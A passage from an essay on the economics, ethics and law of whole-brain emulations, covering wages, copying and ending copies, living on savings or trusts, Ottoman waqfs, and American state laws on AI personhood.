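The operator could easily remove part of the unfairness by copying Ruth first and then tossing a coin to decide which of the two keeps the home and the job. Ruth would then have good reason on Monday to refuse any terms she wasn't willing to face herself. The loser could still change her mind, since people regret losing fair bets too.

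It is hard to say how often copies would object to being ended. Reason's review says they probably would not accept it, which could be a huge source of conflict. It adds that copies with only enough energy and computing time for their tasks would have little opportunity to resist. If so, an operator could easily enforce a binding contract, unless dread made the copies work badly, and a copy who had changed her mind would lose the rest of her life.

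He could instead offer each copy an option to continue. If a share *q* of copies would take it, and continuing costs *K*, he has to set aside about *q* × *K* for each copy he makes. Suppose one copy in ten would choose another year at full speed, which costs $36,500. The option then costs $3,650 per copy. For someone copied to do a ten-year job, that adds 1 per cent to the $365,000 in runtime costs. For a spur who works one eight-hour shift, which costs $33, it multiplies the bill by more than a hundred. The option would also show how many copies choose to go on and how much of their own wages they would give up to do so, which nobody knows now.

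Guaranteed slow running is much cheaper per spur, but the total cost grows as retired spurs accumulate. At 1/1,000 of human speed, a retired spur costs ten cents a day. If one machine runs three spurs a day in eight-hour shifts, it produces 1,000 retired spurs in 333 days, and together they need a second machine. In an economy where hardware doubles every month, the burden is lighter because most of the spurs who have ever lived retired recently. On the same figures, it levels off at about 13 per cent of the hardware that the workers use. Running retired spurs at a millionth of human speed would make the guarantee almost free, but each would experience only about half a minute per year. That might not satisfy a spur who wants to go on living, though somebody could speed her up later.

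### Limits on copying and minimum wages

None of these remedies changes wages. A government could try to raise them directly. Hanson debated this by email in 2006 with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called his forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, agree that regulation could raise wages but would mean fewer emulations. They disagree about whether that is a serious loss and how well anyone could enforce the rules.

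A limit on copying would work by keeping labour scarce. If the government stops issuing permits while engineers still earn $300 a day, an engineer who costs $100 a day to run can save $200 a day. Most of the people shut out would never be created. Hughes thinks this is acceptable because only existing people have rights. Hanson thinks that creating someone with a life worth living is good, so preventing vast numbers of such lives counts against the policy, though not decisively. But some of those shut out might already exist. If restarting a stored person requires a permit, the limit could keep an evicted Ruth in her archive permanently.

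The limit also helps a worker only if she owns her permit. If an investor owns it and charges her $200 a day to use it, she is again left with just enough to pay for running.

Hughes also supports a basic income. If every copy received it, it would reward copying. A grant that covered the cost of running would let a lineage add any number of members without finding work for them, until the government ran out of money. Paying each lineage a fixed amount would avoid this, but each new copy would then reduce the others' share. Hanson kept asking Hughes a related question, which was who would count as poor. A lineage with a billion members might be very rich in total even if each member could barely pay her rent.

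With a minimum wage of $300 a day, employers would hire only engineers whose work was worth at least $300. Those with jobs would be as well off as under the limit on copying. But people could still make more copies than there were jobs, and copies who couldn't find work at that wage couldn't legally offer to work for less. Losing a job this way would be worse for an emulation than the hardship a human would face, because an emulation without savings faces eviction. A minimum wage without a limit on copying could therefore end the lives of people it is meant to help.

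Hughes proposes other rules, including one requiring emulations to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on unpaid activities of their own. An employer would then have to pay for ten hours of runtime to get seven hours of work, so each hour of work would cost about 43 per cent more. The worker would have more leisure, but if competition continued she would be just as close to eviction as before.

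All of these rules give employers a reason to cheat. In Hanson's example, an emulation costs $1 a year to run, the legal wage is $100, and John Smith needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, but he could make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product requires and look for businesses that employ too few. They would also have to prevent "free wage zones" anywhere in the world. Hughes agrees that this would require global governance. Hanson finds it hard to imagine regulation raising wages to more than ten times their unregulated level.

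Hughes replies that people already evade taxes and minimum wages, and that the answer is better enforcement. He says he breaks the speed limit every day on his way to work and has got only two tickets in ten years. Catching every speeder would take far too many police officers, but tracking devices in cars could do it cheaply, and voters could then decide what limit they really wanted. He hopes that technology will also make it cheaper to monitor computers.

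Hanson's assumption that John's copies won't complain seems doubtful. Each lives on $1 a year and could earn $100 in a legal job. If the government promised a legal job to any hidden copy who reported the business, and each copy independently had a one in ten thousand chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be about 63 per cent. The copies aren't really independent, though, and if John is loyal to his own schemes, they may all be loyal too. He could also cut them off from the outside world. But as they diverge, and particularly once he starts ending some of them, he will find it harder to be sure that none will talk.

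### Whether higher wages would encourage slavery

Hanson also objects that a minimum wage could encourage slavery. His Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who argues that there is no point in enslaving a man unless a free worker's wage is well above the cost of keeping him alive. Krugman says that serfdom had withered away by 1300 because most Europeans were so poor. When gunpowder opened the rich lands of Ukraine to settlement in the sixteenth century, labour became scarce, and landowners tied peasants to the land to avoid paying them more. Hanson argues that if emulations cost $10 a year but could earn $100, criminals would want to copy people against their will, hide the copies and make them work. He concludes that letting wages fall to near subsistence would prevent this more reliably than inspecting every computer.

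Higher wages for emulations would make enslaving them more tempting, but history suggests that this incentive isn't decisive. Labour became scarce in western Europe after plague killed much of the population in the fourteenth century, yet serfdom continued to decline. Much depended on whether landowners had the political power to keep their workers. Good laws and security might still prevent most enslavement of emulations.

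Low wages also remove the profit from slavery only if slaves produce no more than free workers. If owners could get more work out of copies by threatening them with pain, as Caplan expects, slavery would be profitable even if free workers earned only subsistence. Another reader of Overcoming Bias argued that if torture really motivated people better than the hope of staying alive, competition would favour workers who volunteered for it, even without slavery. If it didn't, the reader added, an owner would do better to threaten termination. Hanson's remedy is also an odd one for an emulation worried about her runtime, because it protects her from kidnappers by leaving her with hardly anything after she pays for her hardware.

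### Agreements not to compete

Emulations could try to keep wages up by agreeing to limit their numbers. Suppose ten lineages of bridge engineers agree to run 100 copies each. Each engineer costs $100 a day to run and earns $300, so each lineage makes a daily profit of $20,000. Every additional hundred engineers lowers the daily wage by $20. If one lineage secretly doubles its numbers, the wage falls to $280 and its profit rises to $36,000, while each of the others makes $18,000. If all ten double their numbers, the wage falls to $100 and no lineage makes a profit.

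Human workers face a similar problem when they form a union, but an emulated strike-breaker can copy herself to fill every vacancy. Agreements would be easiest to keep in trades with only two or three capable lineages, which could watch one another closely. A single lineage should also find it easier to restrain its own members. In 1994 Hanson suggested that some lineages might decide centrally how many copies to make, so individual members couldn't make more.

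In an exchange with Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that computing time goes to the highest bidder whenever it becomes available, and that many people who could run would rather hand over everything they earn than die. Someone who earns more than her hardware costs would therefore lose her job to a copy of herself who accepts slightly less. Hanson answered that lineages pay for training and marketing, and in return take a contractual share of each copy's wages. A copy can't accept a job at exactly subsistence because she couldn't pay the lineage its share. Lineages that don't insist on their share go bankrupt, since they can't recover what they spent on training.

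The reader wasn't satisfied, because "no contract magically enforces itself". If Ruth has to choose between breaking her contract and being terminated, her lineage has little left to threaten her with. But it may be able to put pressure on firms instead. It could sue any firm that hired a Ruth without permission, or stop supplying that firm with trained engineers. A firm has plenty to lose, so the contract might hold even if every copy wanted to break it.

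If it does hold, the money above subsistence goes to the lineage, and the worker benefits only if the lineage spends it on her. Hanson thinks it might, because copies of one person are so alike that a lineage is better suited than any other organisation to being run by its members. Someone in the same exchange gave an example where the interests of a lineage and its members diverge. When an important new technology appears, the cheapest way for a lineage to learn it may be to train one member, switch off all the others and make new copies of her. Members who inherited the ordinary human wish to stay alive would vote against this, so the most efficient lineages might be those that didn't give them a vote.

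## Paying for runtime from savings: slow running, pausing and trusts

An emulated person with enough savings doesn't need to find work or persuade her lineage to support her. The amount she needs depends on how fast she wants to run, what her money earns, and how long the institutions holding it survive. She has little control over their survival while she is running and none while she is paused.

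### How fast a person can run on interest

Because running costs are proportional to speed, an emulation can pick a speed at which interest pays the whole bill. If she has capital *K* and earns a return *r* per year, her income is *r* × *K* a year. Running at speed *s* costs *c* × *s* a year, where *c* is the cost of a year at human speed. The two are equal when

*s* = *r* × *K* / *c*

At this speed she never touches her capital, so she can keep running for as long as the returns last.

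Suppose Ruth costs $100 a day to run at human speed, or $36,500 a year, and her investments earn 3 per cent a year after inflation. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrations, since nobody knows what the real prices or returns would be. To run at human speed on interest alone, she would need about $1.2 million. If she had only $36,500 invested, the interest would cover running at 3 per cent of human speed, and she would experience about eleven days a year.

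Savers would do far better in the economy that Hanson forecasts. In his 2012 talk, Hanson pointed out that if the economy doubles every week, so does an investment portfolio, and a little initial wealth soon becomes enough to live on. He was talking about humans, but the same would be true of a retired emulation. Take a slower case, in which money doubles every month. The continuous rate of return is then 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 per year. Ruth has been working at speed 1,000 and has saved the cost of one subjective year, which is $36,500 at any speed. If the price of hardware stays constant,

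*s* = 8.3 × 36,500 / 36,500 = 8.3

so she can stop work and run at 8.3 times human speed indefinitely. If the institutions that hold her money last another two years of ordinary time on average, she can expect about 17 subjective years. Had she spent the money at her working speed, she would have had one subjective year, and it would have been over in less than nine hours.

Saving that much looks feasible even on low wages. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson puts a useful career at about a subjective century. Someone who earned 1 per cent more than her running costs and saved the surplus would end that career with a subjective year's costs saved, before interest. At 1,000 times human speed, the career would take about five weeks of ordinary time. But a margin of 1 per cent is thin, and a copy who started in debt might never get to keep it.

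The result is very sensitive to the return. If the boom ended and returns fell to 3 per cent a year, Ruth's $36,500 would support 3 per cent of human speed instead of 8.3 times human speed. The price of hardware matters just as much. If it rises at a rate *g*, her capital has to grow at the same rate to keep her at a constant speed, and the formula becomes

*s* = (*r* − *g*) × *K* / *c*

If cheap AI systems bid up the rent on computers as fast as an emulated person's savings grew, she couldn't run on interest alone at any constant speed. She could protect herself by owning computers, or shares in the firms that rent them out, because her income would then rise with the rent.

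### When it pays to wait

Ruth could also pause herself and let the money grow. After *t* years, her capital would be *eʳᵗ* times as large, where *e* is about 2.718. But something might destroy her money or her archive copy in the meantime. If the risk of losing everything is *h* per year, the chance that nothing goes wrong for *t* years is *e⁻ʰᵗ*. Ignoring the cost of storage, waiting multiplies the subjective time she can expect by

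*eʳᵗ* × *e⁻ʰᵗ* = *e⁽ʳ⁻ʰ⁾ᵗ*

So waiting increases her expected time if *r* is greater than *h* and reduces it if *r* is smaller. With a return of 3 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, a pause of fifty years multiplies her expected time by 2.7, though there is a 39 per cent chance that she never wakes. With a risk of 5 per cent, the same pause cuts her expected time by nearly two-thirds. In that case she should spend the money on running now, preferably at high speed, since a fast subjective day costs no more than a slow one and leaves less time for a disaster.

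Under this rule, as long as *r* stays greater than *h*, it is always better to wait another day, so Ruth never wakes up. Hanson's growth rates make this problem worse. If money doubles monthly and institutions last two years on average, then *r* is 8.3 and *h* is 0.5, and a two-year pause multiplies her expected time by about six million. That average comes from a 37 per cent chance of having 17 million subjective years. Few people would value the last of those years as much as the first, so she has good reason to run on the interest instead, which gives her on average about 17 subjective years (*r*/*h*) for each one she could have bought at the start.

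Falling computer prices are another reason to wait. After Hanson's talk, an audience member pointed out that if the cost of running yourself halves every year, you can wait a year and make two copies for the same money. Hanson agreed that costs would fall, but said the rate might depend more on how many computers people make and use than on time. A cost that halves yearly has the same effect as adding 0.69 to *r*, so even cash that earned no interest would be worth holding.

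The analysis so far leaves out that *r* and *h* depend partly on somebody managing Ruth's investments and defending her title to them. While she is paused, she can't do either of these things or change her plan. If *h* rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, she would want to wake up and spend everything, but someone else has to see the danger and restart her. Running very slowly helps a little. At a thousandth of human speed, she would experience a week-long bank run as ten minutes, which may be long enough to send one message.

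Hanson thinks retirees would be fairly safe. He says we could kill today's retirees and take their property, but we don't, partly because that would threaten the institutions everyone else relies on. In *Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, an online discussion of his ideas, a reader asks how humans would cash in their investments if the emulations decided not to honour the enormous compound interest. Today's retirees are a weak precedent because they are awake, can vote and mostly spend their savings. A retired Ruth who lives on her interest is comparatively easy to tolerate, since her share of an economy that doubles monthly falls by a factor of about 4,000 in a year. If she is paused and reinvests everything, her share doesn't shrink, and she does nothing for others that they would miss.

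### What it would cost never to end a spur

Hanson describes a plumber who works two hours a day. Each morning, an operator makes a thousand copies of him and gives each one a two-hour job. All but one of them end when the job is finished, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of leisure, although his copies have spent most of their combined time working.

Hanson suggests that ending so often might be stressful, and that it would be convenient to retire copies at a thousandth of their speed instead. An employer could pay for this in advance by giving each spur enough capital to run for ever at speed *s*. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

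*K* = *c* × *s* / *r*

With the same monthly doubling, running for ever at a thousandth of human speed requires an endowment of about $4.39. A subjective hour of work costs $4.17, whether the spur does it at human speed or a thousand times faster. Keeping a one-hour spur running for ever therefore roughly doubles its cost, and doing the same for the plumber's two-hour copies would add about half to the cost of his work. If the employer slows the retired spurs to a millionth of human speed, each needs less than half a cent, about a tenth of one per cent of what its hour of work cost. Paying that would put a lineage at very little competitive disadvantage.

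Slowing stops saving money once storage becomes the main expense. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes how Hanson calculated the speed at which computing and memory would cost the same, from estimates of how much of each a brain uses and their relative prices. His estimates ranged from a millionth of human speed to a hundred-trillionth, with a middle value of one ten-billionth. If the speed is a millionth, storage would double the endowment needed for a spur running at that speed, but the doubled endowment would still be only a fifth of one per cent of the cost of the spur's work.

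An employer's promise never to end anyone is cheap mainly because the economy is assumed to grow fast. At a return of 3 per cent a year, an endowment to run a spur at a thousandth of human speed would cost about $1,200, nearly three hundred times the cost of its hour of work. Even a millionth of human speed would cost $1.22, almost a third of the cost of that hour. In a slowly growing economy, an employer who made this promise would have to run retired spurs extremely slowly or use far fewer of them.

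### Whether so slow a life is enough

In two years of ordinary time, a spur retired at a thousandth of human speed would experience about seventeen and a half hours, and one retired at a millionth only about a minute. Grace remarks that at the slowest speeds immortality "looks a lot like dying". A mind that had run at Hanson's middle estimate since the universe began would have experienced about a year. If the emulation economy lasted a thousand years, such a mind would experience about three seconds of it before the next era began.

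Slow running might be enough for a spur who simply dreads being stopped, because nobody ever stops her. If she objects to losing the good things in her future, it helps only if she gets to have them. At a millionth of human speed, she will have almost none of them unless civilisation lasts a very long time, so she is in nearly the same position as someone who is paused.

Running the spur at a thousandth of human speed is a more attractive offer. It costs $4.39, and for the same money the employer could give her about another hour at full speed. The slow option gives her more experience if the institutions behind it last longer than about 44 days, and roughly seventeen times as much if they last two years. She might still choose the hour if she wanted to see somebody who was working at full speed.

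Retiring to a slow speed need not be very lonely. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, whose members would have most of their friends and lovers inside the team and could retire together at the same slow speed. They could talk to one another normally while the outside world seemed to speed up. He thinks this might not be such a bad retirement, since they would see what the future held. It would suit someone like Ruth much less than people whose attachments are within the team, because she wants to watch her sister's children grow up, and at a thousandth of human speed their childhoods would seem to her to last less than a week.

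### Leaving money with a trustee

People who can't look after their own property often use a trust, in which a trustee holds the property and has a legal duty to use it for somebody else, the beneficiary. A paused emulation would need a trustee to invest her money, pay for storage and restart her at the right time. Some people who have arranged for a cryonics organisation to preserve their bodies or heads at low temperature after death, in the hope that someone can later revive them, have already tried to write such instructions.

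Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, keeps money for storage in two linked trusts and aims to pay for storage from their income alone, so that the funding can continue indefinitely. The formula for running on interest applies here, with the storage bill in place of the running cost. Money for the revived person is kept separately. Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust* is a model document for members who can put in at least $500,000. An individual trust cost too much to administer for many others, so Alcor's *Multi-Investor Future Income Trust* pools their savings. The minimum is $25,000, with a flat setup fee of $5,000. Emulated people with small savings, such as a spur with $4.39, would presumably have to pool them too, because keeping separate accounts for each of them would cost too much.

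Lawyers who write these trusts disagree about whom they are for. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) describes the approach of Mark House, an estate lawyer who works with Alcor and estimates he has had about a hundred such clients. He treats the revived person as legally different from the client, partly because he thinks people can't be beneficiaries of their own trusts. Peggy Hoyt, a Florida estate planner, considers the two the same person. She thinks a trust needs active beneficiaries, so she often has it pay the client's family or the cryonics facility until the client is revived.

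They also have to decide what counts as revival. House appoints a "trust protector", a person or body with the power to amend the trust and to rule on whether revival has happened. Hoyt asks her clients for their own definitions. Some insist on waking with all their memories, some would accept a clone, and others don't mind having no body if a computer is running their brain. A paused emulation would be easier to provide for, because an operator has already shown that she can be run, and she could answer questions as soon as she woke. She could instruct the trustee to restart her on a particular date, or when a subjective year costs less than a set amount.

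It is much less clear that revival from cryonics will ever be possible. Victoria Haneman, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that a court would review the trust if revival turned out to be impossible, and that the trust document should name a recipient for the money, such as a charity. But somebody has to decide that revival is impossible, and experts disagree. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, said in its review of a 2019 article on these trusts that the chances of revival are thought to be extremely slim. In a survey of more than 330 American physicians, published in May 2026 and described in the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, about 28 per cent found some form of future revival at least somewhat plausible.

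Arrangements like Hoyt's create a conflict of interest. If a family or a storage company receives money for as long as the client stays frozen, it loses that income by reviving her. A charity that inherits if revival is impossible has a reason to argue that she can't be revived. Ruth could reduce the problem by paying her trustee a large fee on the day she wakes, and by giving someone else the power to replace him. She might also appoint another copy of herself, who would know what she wanted. But copies diverge, and after a few decades the copy might come to think of the money as her own.

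The trustee also has to outlast the pause. House is working with Alcor on committees that would take over when the original protector dies and would appoint new members over time. Steve LeBel, a retired hospital executive who plans to leave $100,000 in such a trust, doesn't want to rely on a bank, so he is trying to persuade the facility that will store him to become a trust company too. That would reduce the chance that his body and his money end up with strangers, but he could lose both if the facility went bankrupt.

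Many American states limit trusts to between 90 and 100 years, so that rich families can't tie up money for generations. Others have relaxed the rule to attract business, and the limit is now 500 years in Arizona and 1,000 in Florida. Even these limits are short for people who run slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, a 90-year trust would cover about 33 subjective days, and a 1,000-year trust in Florida would cover one subjective year. George Bearup, a trust adviser who has not attempted one of these arrangements, asked how anyone could draft for events a thousand years away when nobody knows what the rules will be.

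### How long endowments have lasted

No revival trust is old enough to show how such arrangements fare over time, but Islamic law has had something similar for more than a thousand years. The founder of a waqf gives up property permanently, and a manager spends the income on a purpose the founder chose, such as a soup kitchen, a school or the support of the founder's descendants. Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, argues that people founded waqfs largely to protect their wealth. Rulers often confiscated private property, but they were reluctant to seize waqf property because it was considered sacred and taking it would look impious.

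The best figures on survival concern cash waqfs, which lent out money and spent the interest. Cizakca's *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* analysed registers from the city of Bursa from 1555 to 1823. According to *Decline of the Ottoman Cash Waqfs*, slightly more than a fifth of Bursa's cash waqfs survived for over a century, and waqfs based on real estate probably did better.

If one in five survives a century, and the risk is constant, *h* is about 1.6 per cent a year. A return of 3 per cent would exceed that risk. Someone who paused for a hundred years on those terms would have a one in five chance of twenty times as much subjective time and a four in five chance of none, which averages to four times as much. But if fees took one percentage point a year and taxes took a fifth of the return, she would earn only 1.4 per cent and do better not to wait. At a constant risk of 1.6 per cent, the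 chance of surviving a thousand years is about one in ten million.

In Hanson's fast economy, it also matters whether the risk depends on ordinary time or on the subjective time of the people who run the institutions. A month is about 83 years to a trustee running at speed 1,000, so money that doubles monthly earns only about 0.8 per cent per year of his time. If such trustees failed at the Bursa rate, 1.6 per cent per subjective year, *h* would be about 16 per year of ordinary time, nearly twice *r*. Ruth's expected 17 subjective years would shrink to about six months, and she would do better to spend the money immediately. The risk from earthquakes and worn-out hardware depends on ordinary time, but the risk from embezzlement and political upheaval probably depends on the subjective time of the people responsible. Hanson could reply that their world would change slowly in subjective time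 and so be more stable than Ottoman Bursa. The whole case for living on interest in such an economy depends on whether it would be stable enough, which is hard to judge.

Waqfs failed for several reasons, some of which also apply to trusts for paused people. One reason is that their rules were often too rigid. Cash waqfs had to lend at a fixed rate of interest, and Kuran reports that Cizakca gives this as the reason so few survived. When market rates rose, managers in Bursa borrowed from their own waqfs and lent the money at a profit to moneylenders in other cities. One founder required his waqf to lend at exactly 10 per cent, and only to merchants in the town of Amasya. By default, if a founder had specified that a farm grow cabbages, the manager couldn't turn it into an orchard.

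Vague rules caused trouble too. In 1552 the wife of the Ottoman sultan Suleyman founded a waqf in Jerusalem that ran a huge soup kitchen. She named the poor, the weak and the devout as its beneficiaries, and "the devout" could cover almost any Muslim in the area. By the eighteenth century some of the city's richest families were drawing income from it, and an Ottoman governor had got himself onto the payroll.

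Governments took much of what was left. Earlier attempts had often met strong resistance. Six Mamluk rulers of Egypt tried to confiscate major waqfs in the two and a half centuries before 1517, mostly without success, and when the sultan Mehmed II seized hundreds of waqf villages in the 1470s, his son gave them back. But by the nineteenth century, Kuran argues, corruption and inefficiency had cost the waqfs much of their legitimacy, while governments needed money and saw how much land the waqfs held. Egypt nationalised waqf lands in 1812, and after 1839 an Ottoman ministry controlled waqf income and spent some of it on palaces and foreign debt. Paused savers who reinvested everything could also come to own a conspicuously large share of an economy.

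Unlike the founder of a waqf, who can't change his instructions after he dies, Ruth could revise hers. Her trustee could wake her for a day every ten years, at a cost of $100 plus the expense of finding a computer, and she could read the accounts, change the rules and dismiss him. A dishonest trustee would prefer not to wake her, so she should also tell some friends, or another copy of herself, when to expect her, and give them the right to sue if she doesn't appear.

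### Who would restart an obsolete mind

In the blog post *Why should anyone boot you up*, the software developer Solmaz imagines that an operator stores your brain scan now, but running it only becomes cheap a thousand years later. By then, everyone who cared about you has died. Computing will never be completely free, so somebody has to pay, and you have nothing to offer in return. Solmaz compares himself to an eleventh-century stonemason trying to make a living today. You wouldn't speak the language, and someone would have to take you in and educate you like a child. If engineers could insert the missing knowledge directly, it is unclear whether the result would still be you, and they might as well build a new AI without your memories and personality.

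A trust solves part of this problem, because a trustee with money and a duty to restart Ruth doesn't need to find her useful. But her savings then have to cover her education as well as her life afterwards. Running her for five subjective years of study would alone cost $182,500, five times what she had saved in the earlier example. The longer she waits, the more she will have to learn, so the extra study will use up some of the interest she earns. Waking for a day each decade would help her keep up with the language, but it wouldn't keep her employable as an engineer.

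Without a trust, she depends on somebody wanting to run her in particular. Relatives or other copies in her lineage might, though their interest would probably fade over the centuries. Historians would be glad to interview someone from her time, but if thousands of people from her century are in storage, they might need only a few. Other people might want to run her because she is obsolete and has nobody to protect her, for instance to experiment on her or make her work without pay. If she fears that more than never waking, she can instruct the trustee to erase her archive copy before the money runs out.

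## Legal protection of continued running

A lease on a computer, an employment contract and a letter of instructions to a trustee protect an emulated person only if a court will enforce them. That depends partly on how the court classifies the emulated person. Judges could treat Ruth, the emulated bridge engineer, as software that somebody owns, as the holder of a few private rights, or as a person like any other.

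### Owned software, limited rights and full personhood

If Ruth is owned software, her owner may slow, pause or delete her whenever he likes. If a stranger deletes her, the law treats only the owner as wronged, and he can sue for the value of the file. Aaronson suggests that deleting an emulation seems "at worst like property damage" when other copies exist. A court that regarded Ruth as software would treat deleting her last copy as property damage too. She couldn't bring a case herself, so her only lawful options would be to plead with her owner or find a friend to buy her.

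The law does protect some things that people own, such as animals, which many countries protect from cruelty. But *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) notes that the main American animal welfare statute leaves out farm animals, as well as the rats and mice that laboratories use most. Such laws also restrict causing suffering more than killing. A similar law for emulations might forbid Ruth's owner to torture her but let him delete her painlessly.

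Limited private rights would give Ruth more protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, see a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue those who injure them. The owner of Ruth's hardware could then stop her only when their contract allowed it. If she owned the hardware, nobody else could lawfully switch it off.

But owning property doesn't give someone a legal right to live. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, a law review article on whether artefacts could be legal persons, points out that American corporations own property and have a right to free speech, yet their owners can dissolve them with almost no restraint. An emulation with a corporation's legal status could be rich and still have no legal grounds to object to her deletion.

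If Ruth is a full legal person, deleting her would presumably be a form of homicide, at least when no other copy survives. She could ask a judge to forbid it, and the police could intervene without her asking. But full legal personhood would not give her a general claim to other people's computers. If the owner of the computer Ruth runs on took it back, a court would have to decide whether he had evicted her or killed her. The closest human case may be a hospital taking back a ventilator that a patient still needs.

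Hubbard argues that an artefact should own itself if it can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of itself and a plan for its life that it cares about carrying out, and can live with others on terms of at least mutual self-interest. He imagines a university computer system that claims to be a person and offers 70 per cent of its capacity in return for power and upkeep. A good emulation of Ruth would pass his test, since the human Ruth would.

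Hubbard argues mainly from John Locke, whose theory of rights shaped American law. Locke derived equal rights from equal faculties, so it shouldn't matter that somebody manufactured an emulation. The manufacturer might answer that he owns whatever his labour produces, but parents don't own their children. Hubbard would let a company recover its investment as a debt if the artefact could repay it, though an emulation on a subsistence wage might never be able to.

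Hubbard also cites Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee or hold constitutional rights, and he criticised the argument that a machine must always lack something essential to a person. That argument is weaker against an emulation than against other software, because an emulation reproduces the causes of a human's behaviour. The argument would still apply if consciousness needs living tissue. If an emulation could be a trustee, Ruth's teaching copy could lawfully look after her railway copy's savings during a pause.

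### What the law said by late 2026

Nobody has yet asked a court to rule on an emulated human. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect digital people to have no legally protected rights by default. Several American states have passed laws that would make it harder to grant them any.

Tennessee's law is the clearest. In April 2026 the state enacted a rule that no machine, hardware, algorithm, AI or "software program" counts as a "person" anywhere in its code, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The words "software program" cover an emulated human almost by definition. The sponsors don't seem to have had emulated people in mind, since their announcement, the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), is about chatbots and robot chief executives. A sympathetic judge might give weight to that, but the wording leaves little room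 for an exception.

Utah's earlier law is less clear about emulated people. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids courts and other public bodies from recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, land, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and several other things. It doesn't mention emulated people, and the chapter doesn't define artificial intelligence. Ruth's lawyer could argue that Ruth has a copied human intelligence, not an artificial one. The state could reply that she is then an inanimate object. She would also struggle to qualify as a human being, which the Utah Code defines as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. If she lost, she would be denied even limited rights, because the chapter's definition of legal personhood includes the rights of persons who are not individuals, such as companies.

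SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Idaho and North Dakota have also passed such measures. In spring 2026 the Oklahoma House approved such a bill by 94 votes to 2, according to LexBlog. Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* describes an Ohio proposal that would declare AI systems "nonsentient". The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, like its predecessor, *HB 1462*, would do the same and would also bar AI systems from being anyone's spouse. If a court decided that Ruth was an AI system, her own evidence that she feels things would be legally irrelevant under such a declaration.

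Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma lawmaker who filed a bill of this kind, told the Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN. He wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. That is a sensible aim, but a legislature could achieve it for emulations by making their manufacturers liable, without deciding whether emulations are persons. State legislatures can also repeal these laws, and state laws can't override the federal constitution, which protects "any person" against loss of life without due process. SAN quotes the lawyer Katherine Forrest as saying that the word "person" has had a very flexible meaning in American history.

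The human Ruth's rights would do little to help her emulation. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* compares destructive scanning to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. American states generally count someone as dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, and a running copy doesn't obviously change that. Her property would pass to her heirs. Courts carry out the wishes of the dead through wills, and California gives a dead celebrity's heirs control over commercial use of the celebrity's name and face for seventy years. Ruth's heirs might use that right to stop a company from selling her likeness, but the emulation couldn't use it against them.

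A person who wanted protection today would therefore have to arrange it through living people. She could sign a contract with the scanning company that her executor could enforce after her death. She could also leave money in trust for the emulation's care. Many American states allow such trusts for pets, which aren't legal persons either. However, many of those states follow a model code that limits most other trusts without a human beneficiary or a charitable purpose to twenty-one years, and an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would experience about a week in that time.

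### Owning the machine

In a 2014 paper that Chomanski quotes, Anders Sandberg, an early writer on the ethics of brain emulation, argued that emulated people are unusually exposed. Anybody with access to the computer can erase or alter them, or copy them without leaving a trace. Sandberg proposed that they should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. He thought encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help too.

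Owning her computer would protect Ruth from eviction, but she could still lose power if she didn't pay her electricity bill. And if a court could seize the computer to pay her creditors, as it seizes a bankrupt's car, owning it would protect her only until her first serious debt. The law could exempt her hardware, as it exempts a human debtor's kidneys, but then she couldn't offer it as security. Lenders would be slower to finance new copies, which would make them harder to create.

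Where an emulation can't own anything, a company might own the computer for her. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), as introduced, kept corporations within the definition of a person. Yampolskiy's *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a legal analysis of software that controls companies, according to which one can form a company in some places in an hour for seventy dollars. If copies of the software ran companies in three jurisdictions, an order against two of them would not affect the third. That would help a line of copies survive, but it would not protect a copy whose company a court had shut down. The people who lawfully controlled the company could also sell the emulation at any time.

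A more basic weakness of property and contract rights is that a deleted person can't sue. If her claim passes to her heirs, the defendant owes them money, but he may think deleting her is worth that much. If she has no heirs and nobody else may sue, he pays nothing. Chomanski suggests a remedy for emulated animals that would also suit this case. The law could let any outsider sue on the victim's behalf and keep part of the damages, giving people a financial reason to look for abuse.

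Chomanski doubts that Sandberg's legal protections would work on their own, because the officials enforcing them would be as self-interested and ignorant as the people they supervised. He would let emulations pay competing firms for protection and choose their citizenship. Competition might well produce better protection, but a spur couldn't afford it, and an owner who keeps an emulation offline won't tell her that she has a choice. These schemes would mostly help emulations who already had money and a way to leave.

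### Forbidding deletion

Direct protections apply whether or not the emulation owns anything. The simplest is a ban on deletion. Bradley and Saad give an argument for one in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). They imagine a company, OpenMind, that builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure she shares human values, the company tests her for millions of subjective years and deletes copies along the way. Bradley and Saad say that, by ordinary moral standards, many of these copies are distinct people, and destroying a person usually wrongs them.

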